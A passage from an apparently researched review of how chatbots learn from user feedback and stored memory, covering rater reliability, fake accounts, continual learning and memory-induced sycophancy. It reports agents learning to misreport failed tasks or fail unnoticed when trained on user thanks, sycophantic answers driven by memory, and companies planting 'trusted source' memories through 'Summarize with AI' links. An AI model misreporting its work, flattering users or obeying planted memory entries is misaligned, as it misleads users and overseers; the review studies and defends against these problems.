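Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, compare raters with each other instead. For each possible true answer (A is better, B is better or a tie), they estimate how often each rater gives each of the three answers. Comparisons on which reliable raters disagree then count for less in training. On MultiPref, the method treated 29% of comparisons as ties and dropped them, whereas simple averaging identified 12% as ties. With the most common form of preference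 training, a Llama 3 model's score on the same test rose only from 39.5% to 40.7%, though some other combinations of model and training method gained much more.

MultiPref's raters were annotators, and a company can check annotators with questions whose answers it knows. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that this doesn't work for ordinary users, who choose their own questions. They propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Careful users should prefer the stronger model's answer more often, while those who click at random will choose each about equally:

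P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + a × (m − ½)

Here m is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and a is the user's actual attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If m is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for someone clicking at random.

In tests with 400 simulated users, dropping the least attentive fifth before training raised the trained model's win rate by one to six percentage points. Dropping users didn't help when both answers in a comparison came from the same model, because the method couldn't distinguish careful users from careless ones. A company using this method would therefore have to show people some worse answers. It would also have to assume that careful users with different interests prefer the stronger model's answers about equally often.

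These methods all measure whether a rater agrees with other raters, with a model, or with a prediction about which answer people should prefer, not whether the rater is right. If most users sincerely like flattery, as some of the evidence on ratings suggests, those users will look reliable. Trust scores can help filter out random clicking and some sabotage, but they probably would not have prevented the flattery in GPT-4o.

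### Honest people who look like trolls

Suppose a Muslim user labels ten messages, four of which contain veiled insults to Muslims. The user labels these four unsafe, but the classifier has learned from people who missed such insults and predicts they are safe. If the system removes anyone who disagrees with the classifier on more than 30% of messages, it will discard all ten labels, including the only correct labels for the four insults.

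Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often this happens, using two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers, people who answer without real effort. In one, 123 people had rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of them were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, including 40 spammers.

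Three common methods for finding unreliable raters often removed honest people with unusual opinions instead. On the chatbot conversations, two of the methods did better than removing nobody, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4% of raters. On the survey, none of the methods beat removing nobody. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than give random ones. This is discouraging for chatbots, because few users will ever rate as many as 350 conversations. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using other evidence, such as how long a person spends on each answer.

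A system can reduce the harm to minorities by letting different groups have different correct answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate true label for each group, then judges raters against their own group. In simulations where 20% of raters belonged to a minority, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumed a single true label.

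Recovering a small group's opinion takes many more ratings. When a group made up 30% of raters, five ratings per item were enough to recover its opinion 92% of the time. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15. On real data, the method helped a model predict what different groups considered polite, but made no significant difference in predicting what they considered offensive.

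The developer also has to know which group each user belongs to. Ivey and colleagues mention that the developer could infer the groups from users' ratings, but they didn't test this. Trolls who coordinate their ratings could then look like a minority with its own point of view.

Honest users can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose an answer without having any real preference, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how a rater's state may shift their choices. A single lifetime score for each user doesn't capture this inconsistency, or the fact that a person may be reliable about cooking but not about vaccines. Scoring each subject separately would need even more data.

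### New users and extra accounts

Most users will have given very little feedback. Users reacted positively or negatively in about 3% of the health conversations described earlier. At that rate, collecting ten reactions from one person would take about 310 conversations. Ten choices are also too few for Cai and Li's test, because a careful user would pick the stronger model about seven times, and someone clicking at random would have a 17% chance of picking it at least seven times. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had simply labelled too few items for a stable estimate.

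One remedy is to start everyone at the average and let their own record gradually take over:

trust = (k × average + sum of the user's scores) ÷ (k + number of scores)

Suppose the average is 0.8 and k is 10. A troll whose messages score 0.3 has a trust of 0.63 after five messages and 0.38 after fifty. Starting new users at the average is fair to newcomers, but a troll who opens a new account after every five messages will never fall below 0.63. Starting everyone lower would limit such trolls, but the system would also learn less from honest newcomers.

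Many accounts can also change what the system treats as normal. Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Its software publishes a note only if people with different leanings find it helpful, and removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the real software on simulated ratings from 10,750 accounts.

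In the simulation, removing bad raters worked well while there were few of them. Once about 12% of accounts consistently marked down helpful notes, the system published only unhelpful ones. The bad raters had shifted the consensus, so the software no longer recognised them as outliers. They didn't have to coordinate to do this. That 12% was about 1,300 accounts, which one person with a program might manage to run if accounts are easy to open.

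Community Notes makes a different kind of decision from a chatbot's training system, so the 12% figure may not apply to chatbots. But the SafetyMix methods also judge users against what the system has learned from everyone, and could fail in a similar way. A company could make extra accounts harder to open by requiring a phone number or proof of identity, though it would then have to collect more personal information about its users.

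### Keeping records on users

To score users, a company has to keep their ratings linked to their accounts. Even with names replaced by random codes, a list of the people who disagree with the majority about religion or politics is sensitive. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could increase the collection of personal data such as race, age and gender, but they think fairer treatment of minorities outweighs the risk.

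Protecting raters' identities also makes these methods harder to study. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, doesn't identify its raters, so they treated the first rater listed for every item as one person, the second as another, and so on. A chatbot company could limit the privacy risk by deleting its trust scores after each round of training, but every troll would then start the next round with no record of past behavior.

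## Can a system tell which user reactions are worth learning from?

Even an honest user with a reliable record can react in a way that is easy to misread. Suppose a shopping assistant fails to find a pair of shoes, and the shopper thanks it for trying and leaves. A program that treats thanks as approval will train the assistant to repeat the failure.

The lack of a reaction is ambiguous too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but doesn't copy it. It also notes that some answers prompt reactions more often than others. People probably copy code more often than advice about a quarrel, so a system that counts copying as approval would mostly learn about code.

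### Finding feedback in ordinary chats

Developers can have a language model search conversations for feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports extracting more than 170,000 pieces this way. It sorts feedback into one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, supplies a correction, or asks for something that was missing.

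Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, worked with WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing them. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. The researchers then built a larger dataset in four steps:

1. A language model sorts each follow-up into one of five levels: rejection, correction, unclear, engagement (such as a relevant further question) or clear satisfaction. Without strong evidence, it chooses "unclear".
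2. If an unclear message comes within two turns of an approving one and is close to it in meaning, the program counts it as approval too. This added about 12,000 positive examples.
3. The language model looks for users who complained because the chatbot had rightly refused a request, and corrects those labels.
4. The program drops everything that is still unclear, which left about 186,000 rated answers.

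A reward model trained on these answers did about as well on standard tests as larger ones trained on people's deliberate comparisons. The third step changed only 572 labels but had a large effect. A smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time with this step and 28.5% without it, because the uncorrected complaints had taught it to dislike refusals in general. For the same reason, the version trained without the step was better at preferring a helpful answer when the request was harmless (97% against 72%).

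Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Such praise is clear and sincere, so a program that interpreted reactions perfectly would still learn the wrong thing from it.

Finding the feedback is also difficult. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then had GPT-4o mini look for feedback in them. Its recall was 36% and its precision 61%. Newer models may do better, but users often give no feedback to find. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that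 anything was wrong. Many of these users sent only one message, but even in longer conversations, users gave no sign of about half of the failures.

Some dissatisfaction shows in the wording of messages that contain no open complaint. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, compared people's messages with their own reports of whether they were dissatisfied. Models trying to detect dissatisfaction were scored on precision averaged over different levels of recall. The best reached about 33%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing, so wording is a real but weak signal for deciding what a chatbot should learn.

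### Turning complaints into training data

A complaint often explains what to change, so a developer can use it to improve the answer instead of just marking it down. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Meta researchers Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) call their version of this "reinforcement learning from human interaction". They first sorted the messages in WildChat and found that in 26.5% of them, users retried the same request with some feedback, such as "i said 2000 + word". After the fifth turn of a conversation, the figure was 83%.

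For each of these messages, the model rewrites its earlier answer using the user's feedback. Preference training then treats the rewrite as the better answer and the original as the worse one. The model also receives a short profile of the user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations. When a request has no useful follow-up, the model instead writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the profile picks the best and the worst.

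A filter discards a rewrite if the reward model scores it lower than the original. It also drops pairs if the original is very short or scores very badly, or if the two scores are far apart, because such pairs often come from unclear requests.

Jin and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on the rewrites and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. With users' profiles available, its win rate rose from 31% to 55%. A version trained on rewrites made without the feedback reached 47%, so the feedback accounted for about 8 of the 24 points. Ten people compared the trained model with the original small model and preferred the trained one 73% of the time. Without the filter, the gain was only 2.5 points.

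In a separate test, simulated users told the model which step of a maths solution was wrong, without correcting it. Training on the rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. These users pointed out only real errors. The filter for real users' feedback checks whether the reward model scores the rewrite highly, not whether the user was right. If a user insists that Sydney is Australia's capital and the reward model gives higher scores to agreement, the false rewrite can pass.

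Filtering may matter less with other training methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues used no reward model. Their method compares a model's word probabilities before and after it is given the user's follow-up. Three of their four models improved or held steady on every test. The fourth gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost about 1 point on hard maths and coding questions. However, they started from a curated part of WildChat and, like Jin and colleagues, trained on a fixed set of conversations.

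Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, also keep the user's words instead of reducing them to a score. Their model learns which answers tend to receive which feedback, and the developer then asks it for an answer of the kind that receives praise. In odds, this amounts to

odds of a good answer = odds before × [ P(praise if good) ÷ P(praise if bad) ]

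If users thank the chatbot for 80% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, a thank-you raises the odds that the answer was good by only a third. Keeping the exact wording of the thanks helps if users phrase it differently after a good answer, but not if they can't tell whether the answer was good.

### A model that learned every night

Small errors in reading reactions could build up if a model keeps learning from them. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with 127 simulated runs lasting from several days to a year, most of them in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day, a model with 0.6 billion weights tried to buy 30 items that matched a user's requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge chose which attempts to learn from. Overnight, Kongsilp's program trained an adapter on that day's chosen attempts and those from recent days.

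The model also took a regular exam on 50 other shopping tasks. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched the requests, and buying nothing earned 0. The judges were:

- An oracle, which accepted an attempt if the purchase matched the request well enough.
- A fixed rule, which knew what kind of reaction the simulated user had chosen to give and so never misread one.
- The model itself, judging its own work either with or without the user's words.
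- A reaction reader, a separate small model that saw the request and the user's reaction but never the assistant's work. Kongsilp kept it frozen, meaning that its weights didn't change during a run, so the learning model couldn't influence how it was judged.

Kongsilp built three versions of the reader. The table shows the average score after 14 days, with five runs for each judge except where noted. "Plain" users reacted with fixed sentences that matched the result. "Realistic" users could also be polite, vague or resigned, and Google's Gemini worded their reactions.

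| Judge | Simulated user | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Plain | 14 |
| Oracle | Plain | 63 |
| Fixed rule | Plain | 42 |
| Model alone (4 runs) | Plain | 27 |
| Model with user's words | Plain | 23 |
| Basic reader | Plain | 40 |
| Broader reader | Realistic | 23 |
| Two-question reader | Realistic | 45 |

With the oracle, the model reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When it judged its own work without the user's words, it learned almost as fast, averaging 55 on day 7, but lost about half of that in the second week. Including the user's words in its judgments didn't prevent this decline.

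Kongsilp followed five more self-judging runs for a year, this time with the user's words. They peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. A single run with the oracle ended the year at 61. Four adapter designs showed the same decline, including two that froze older learning to protect it.

One likely cause of the gap is that 17 to 47% of the lessons in the self-judging runs were failed attempts, though self-judging runs with more failures didn't reliably end up worse. Also, with every judge except the oracle, the model got a second try after a bad attempt, and successful retries went into training. Kongsilp didn't test an oracle with retries, so part of the gap may come from the retries.

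### Telling thanks from approval

The basic reader learned mostly from the WildChat reactions that Peng and colleagues had labelled. The plain user expressed approval only after a fully correct purchase, so each run had at most seven lessons in two weeks, compared with about 250 for the oracle. Four of the five runs still ended between 34 and 59. The fifth accepted no lessons and ended at 6.

In a separate check, the basic reader scored "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. Kongsilp trained the broader reader on more varied reactions, including sarcasm and reluctant acceptance, and tested it with the realistic user. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, close to the oracle's 62. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

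In each of the collapsed runs, the assistant had learned that night from one to three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up. In one, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction its top score, with 92% confidence.

The third version first estimates whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. It goes on to estimate whether the verdict is good or bad only if it is at least 80% confident that there is one. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the broader reader. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, such as a short "ok, thanks", down from 70%.

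With the two-question reader, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four then dropped to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. By then, the reader worked no better than letting the model judge itself.

Kongsilp designed the two-question reader after seeing the give-ups, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers message, so its success at spotting give-ups is not an independent test. A larger reader might not solve the problem either. The 32-billion-weight model that labelled the readers' training data classed as approval half of the sarcastic reactions it had written itself.

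### Thanks from people who couldn't see the result

The shopper in WebShop always knew what the assistant had bought. Kongsilp also tested the two-question reader in τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation designed by other researchers. There, an agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans in a database the customer can't see. Even before training, 20 of the 34 conversations the reader accepted were failures.

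During the 30-day runs, in about 80% of the accepted conversations, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights, but the agent didn't do it. The customer replied in French that it was perfect, and the reader accepted the conversation with 99% confidence. The reader had interpreted the reply correctly, but the customer was mistaken about the result.

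A model with 1.7 billion weights completed 23% of the exam tasks at the start of these runs and 4% at the end. The smaller model's completion rate fell from 21% to 15%. Each model had only three runs, but the declines make sense, since training rewarded the models for failing in ways customers didn't notice.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) found a related problem with agents that operate computers. Simulated users often thought a failed task was complete, and they were more satisfied when the agent misreported the result. If a developer trained an agent on that satisfaction, the agent could learn to misreport.

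Most factual questions to a chatbot resemble the customer-service test more than the shop. Someone who asks whether antibiotics cure colds usually can't check the answer during the conversation, so even sincere thanks are weak evidence that it was true. A user who runs a piece of code can see whether it works, so their reaction is better evidence.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because politeness doesn't affect these actions. Cursor does something similar by tracking whether its assistant's edits stay in a user's code. But a person who believes a false answer about history may never do anything that reveals the mistake.

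### A few clean lessons or many doubtful ones

Kongsilp compared 97 of the 14-day shop runs, leaving out those that never learned anything. Runs with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81 (−1 would mean that a larger share always came with a lower score), or −0.61 without the oracle's runs.

The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failed attempts and so has nothing else to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all runs started at about the same level. Among the 20 runs with a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. The other 13 all ended at 28 or higher, except the one that never learned.

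An example shows why the beginning is so risky. Suppose the assistant makes 30 attempts a day. A lenient reader accepts 40% of the successes and 8% of the failures, while a strict one accepts 10% and 0.5%. The table shows how many lessons each provides per day.

| Reader | Weak model: 5 successes, 25 failures | Good model: 25 successes, 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 lessons, 50% failures | 10.4 lessons, 4% failures |
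| Strict | 0.6 lessons, 20% failures | 2.5 lessons, 1% failures |

The lenient reader is dangerous for the weak model but gives the good one plenty of fairly clean lessons. A developer might therefore start with a strict reader and relax it as the model improves, though Kongsilp didn't test this. A commercial chatbot answers most questions well from the start, but it may perform like the weak model on recent news or obscure subjects.

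Strictness also leaves the model with few lessons. In the four runs that faded, only 2 to 10% of the lessons were failures, but the model had about two lessons a day, compared with the oracle's 20. It learned from only 10 to 13% of its own good attempts. This scarcity may have caused the fading, although the basic reader's runs had even fewer lessons and held their gains for two weeks. Limiting an oracle to two lessons a day would show whether scarcity was the cause, but Kongsilp hasn't run that test.

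Even correct lessons can do harm if most of them come from one kind of task. In the customer-service test, about three-quarters of the oracle's lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. The larger model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its retail score fell from 11% to 6%, a change small enough to be chance. Its score on phone plans, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. A chatbot that learned only from tasks where users could clearly judge the result, such as coding, might similarly get better at those tasks and worse at everything else.

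These results are easy to overstate. In the shop, the model mostly learned to finish a purchase. It bought something in 19% of exam tasks at the start and in 99% after two weeks with the oracle, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, it had almost stopped buying. One bad lesson could undo such a simple habit in a tiny model, but a large chatbot trained on millions of conversations would probably be much harder to disrupt. Real users may also be more or less polite than simulated ones.

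### Corrections that model judges miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers to hard questions, such as swapping a cause and its effect. Models then revised each answer with or without a short comment from a simulated user explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 86% of the errors without the comment and 96% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, corrected just under half without it and about 80% with it. Even a comment as vague as "Wrong." helped a little.

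The researchers also collected negative feedback from real chats. A model removed feedback that applied only to one person, such as a user's remark that the pasta recipe they had asked for should be vegan, and kept 48%. In 1,000 cases that passed this filter, using the feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for the smaller model.

The next test explains why other researchers had found such feedback disappointing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. It chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, which seems to have swayed the judge. Models were also worse at recognising a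 correction if they couldn't have made it themselves.

This may account for some of Liu and colleagues' results. They had a reward model compare new answers that used the feedback with new answers written from scratch. In one set of chats, the answers that used feedback won 48% of comparisons when the reward model was given the feedback, but only 19% when it wasn't. Training on them usually helped on short test questions, but on longer ones it did worse than training on answers written from scratch. Language models also scored those tests, so the same weakness could have affected the scores. It can't be the full explanation, since o3 judged Jin and colleagues' model better when its training had used feedback.

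Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results conflict with Kongsilp's much less than the conclusions suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed all positive feedback at the start, so their data didn't include the polite thanks that caused Kongsilp's collapses. They also used each complaint to revise one answer and trained no model, so their experiment couldn't reveal errors that build up over weeks. Complaints may well be informative while thanks are unreliable. The two studies also agree that language models are poor judges of work they couldn't have done better themselves.

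The evidence from real chats is also limited because an answer counted as fixed if it did what the feedback asked, whether or not the user was right. The automatic check agreed poorly with human annotators on these cases, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. So the experiment shows that models can follow corrections, but it provides little evidence about how often real users' corrections are true.

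The harder conflict is over filtering. Jin and colleagues' training barely worked until a reward model had screened the rewrites, yet a model that can't recognise a correction may screen out the ones the chatbot needs. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' checks, the judge chose the right answer at least 96% of the time when two answers differed only in the planted error. A developer might therefore get round the problem by asking for the smallest revision that deals with a complaint, which would leave fewer changes of style to affect the judge's choice. Nobody has yet tested whether a chatbot trained on such revisions would learn more.

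## How is a chatbot's stored memory kept free of false and biased content?

A single remark saved to a chatbot's memory can change its answers in the user's next conversation, whereas training usually needs many samples to change its behaviour. This leaves less time to catch a mistake in memory, but the mistake is easier to find and undo.

### From a remark to a later answer

Memory systems typically work in four steps:

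1. A language model chooses what to save. According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, this can happen after every turn, as in ChatGPT, or at the end of a session, as in Claude.
2. The model writes a short entry, such as "User is vegetarian".
3. In a later conversation, the program retrieves entries related to the new question. Many chatbots skip this search and use the whole list.
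4. The program inserts the entries into the model's input along with the question.

Unlike a fact in the model's weights, a memory entry takes effect at once, people can read and delete it, and it normally affects only one user. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports that memory is on by default in most major commercial assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and that some systems may keep internal entries that users can't see.

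Suppose a user says, "Antibiotics always clear up my colds." The chatbot corrects this, but the user isn't convinced, and "Antibiotics work for the user's colds" is saved to memory. A month later the user asks how to get over a cold before a wedding. Because of the saved entry, the chatbot may suggest asking a doctor for antibiotics, even though the question didn't mention them. If the entry were "The user believes antibiotics cure colds, and the chatbot disagreed", the chatbot would be more likely to suggest rest and explain why antibiotics won't help.

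The verb used in a stored memory strongly affects whether a chatbot acts on it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a false memory entry about an employee's access rights, then had them decide on the employee's requests. When the entry was a plain statement, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Adding "a user states" made almost no difference to four of the models and reduced the fifth's rate to 47%. With "a user thinks", no model granted any requests. The models were responding to the doubt in "thinks", not to the claim's source.

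Memory software tends to remove the doubt that users express. In one of Kwon's tests, the products Mem0 and LangMem recorded every hedged remark as a confident statement of fact. The obvious remedy is to record how certain the user was. Adding "believes" to every entry would be a mistake, because it would cast doubt on entries that a chatbot should take seriously, such as "The user is allergic to penicillin."

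### Does memory increase sycophancy?

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks and made a memory profile from each student's conversations. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without the profiles, and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking. The profiles raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

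In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of memory from that of the conversation. Simulated users expressed a mistaken view, and the chatbot politely corrected them. A model then answered a question on the same subject. The sycophancy rate was the share of questions the model had answered correctly without any history but now answered with the user's mistake.

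On moral dilemmas with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2's rate was about 6% when it had the full earlier conversation and 41% when it had only Mem0's entries. On science and medical questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%. The rates rose mainly because Mem0 saved the user's claim and dropped the chatbot's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. When the user had been right, Mem0's entries helped the model correct its answers to 87% of the moral questions it had originally got wrong.

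*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on factual questions, and all seven made both models tested less accurate. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 74% of questions correctly without memory and 56 to 63% with it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that sycophantic failures rose from 19% without memory to between 37% and 45% with it.

Pulipaka and colleagues found by far the highest rate of sycophancy, a median of about 97% across 18 models. But they had searched for combinations of memory entries and questions that would make models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was sycophantic. Their result shows that nearly every model can be made to give sycophantic answers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

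There is less evidence about stereotypes. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested how well 15 models understood people's emotions. Adding a user profile to memory significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse, and the models showed biases related to the user's demographic group. In a preliminary test of GPT-5.1, *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) added true statements of a user's values to a demographic profile. The model's answers became more stereotyped, probably because values such as "strongly values family" also suggest which groups a person belongs to. Checking entries for truth would not prevent this, so a developer has to compare the model's answers with different profiles in memory, much like the group-swap test for filters.

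### Choosing and writing entries

Memory software doesn't sort good feedback from bad very well on its own. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested three memory systems on 11 datasets, including legal, academic and everyday tasks. A language model simulated the user's feedback on the chatbot's answers, often guided by the correct answer or a marking scheme. None of the systems consistently did better than simply storing past conversations and searching them. On legal and academic tasks, performance fluctuated as feedback accumulated, which the researchers took as a sign that the systems couldn't filter it effectively. The simulated feedback was reasonably accurate, so mistaken users would presumably make filtering harder.

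Keeping the chatbot's side of the conversation helps keep false and biased content out of stored memory. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, a memory system for chatbots, and also checked how well it remembered facts from long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
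| Warning that entries may be mistaken | 27% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Chatbot's replies included | 20% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the conversation instead of entries | 13% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries did best on every measure, but the researchers don't recommend them as a replacement yet. Their version couldn't update old summaries, so contradictions would build up over time. Including the chatbot's replies also often led Mem0 to record both the mistake and the correction as the user's own view.

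A more precise solution is to record where each entry came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each entry's source type, time, supporting evidence, confidence level and any later changes. Among existing products, Mem0 loses the source when it updates an entry, Memobase deletes the source, and Supermemory keeps the original passage, according to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026).

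In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of writing memory entries with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model sometimes gave a claim more authority than its source justified, for example by recording a third party's report as a fact about the user. In the remaining combination, the model saved none of these claims. When the researchers made the models save a particular claim, the models overstated its authority in 56% of cases. Instructing them to record who made the claim and any uncertainty about it reduced this to 10%.

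The researchers then built a system that labelled each entry with its source and kept the label. The labels reduced the rate of unauthorised actions, such as changing a booking because someone else suggested it, from 16.9% of cases to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

Kwon had much less success with labels. Tagging a false entry as "unverified" reduced wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. One possible reason is that Zhan and colleagues tied their labels to rules about what an entry may be used for, while "unverified" leaves that up to the model. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

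A source label doesn't solve the antibiotics problem either. Zhan and colleagues gave users' own statements the highest authority. Users are the best authority on their preferences, such as where to sit or how they like their answers, and usually on their own circumstances, but not on medical claims such as whether antibiotics kill viruses. A memory system therefore needs to separate preferences from factual claims. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a store that keeps source evidence separate from the claims it treats as true.

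Inferences about the user need similar care. The guidelines in *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) don't allow a model to infer that a user values something they enjoy without separate evidence. For instance, if someone asks for halal recipes, the chatbot could save the food preference without inferring the person's religion or political views.

### Checking and confirming

Software can compare a proposed entry with the user's words before saving it. *Eywa* (2026) describes a system that looks for overlapping wording, checks dates and amounts exactly, and preserves negation and uncertainty. In one audit, the system rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly because they had too little support in the text or contained invented details. This catches the program's mistakes, but an accurate record of a user's false belief would still pass, so claims about medicine or current events also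 need the kind of fact-checking described earlier.

Combining true statements can also create a false one. Suppose a user with a cold took antibiotics on Monday and felt better on Friday. The memory entry "antibiotics cured the user's cold" adds a causal claim that those two facts don't establish. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) argues for checking that the evidence supports an entry's whole meaning, including any causal claim.

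The chatbot could also ask the user to confirm an entry. At present, it saves most entries without being told to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries were saved without a direct command from the user, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found much the same for 95% of 7,051 updates. Neither study tested confirmation. Confirmation should catch wrong inferences, but a user with a false belief about antibiotics would approve an entry that repeats it, and people who see a request after every conversation may stop reading them. It makes sense to ask only about entries that could do harm, such as those about health, money or whom to trust.

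Confirmation would be especially useful against planted recommendations. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using web links, often behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, to prompt assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. The success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time.

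Microsoft's Copilot filters known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved memories. A link can fill in the message box for the user, so a developer should treat that text as outside content until the user approves it. Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead and to remove saved entries they don't remember creating. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a stricter rule that a system may present a claim supported only by third parties as unverified, but never as fact.

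### Checking again before use

Some bad entries will get through, and good ones can be irrelevant to a new question. Retrieving fewer entries reduces sycophancy, but it also makes the chatbot miss helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for retrieving an entry. At the strictest setting, sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful entries rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the entries instead, sycophancy hardly changed.

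Instructions have similar drawbacks. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when a past preference conflicted with evidence, particularly if the model had the full dialogue, but its scores for using preferences properly fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" made average results worse in all four set-ups tested. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers an explanation. It found that the parts of a model that make it defer to users also help it use new information, so suppressing deference can weaken that ability too.

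Giving a chatbot a second source to check works better than warning it about an entry. When Kwon told models not to trust an entry, they referred every decision to someone else, even when the entry was correct. When the three models tested this way could also look up the employee in an official directory, they made every decision correctly. The directory was always right in this test, unlike real sources. Still, a chatbot answering the question about the cold can check the user's belief against a medical reference.

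### Expiry, correction and deletion

Memory entries that were once true can become false. Kwon tested two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, on simulated conversations in which an employee had administrator rights and later lost them. If the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the entry and the model made no wrong decisions. If it didn't, the model wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

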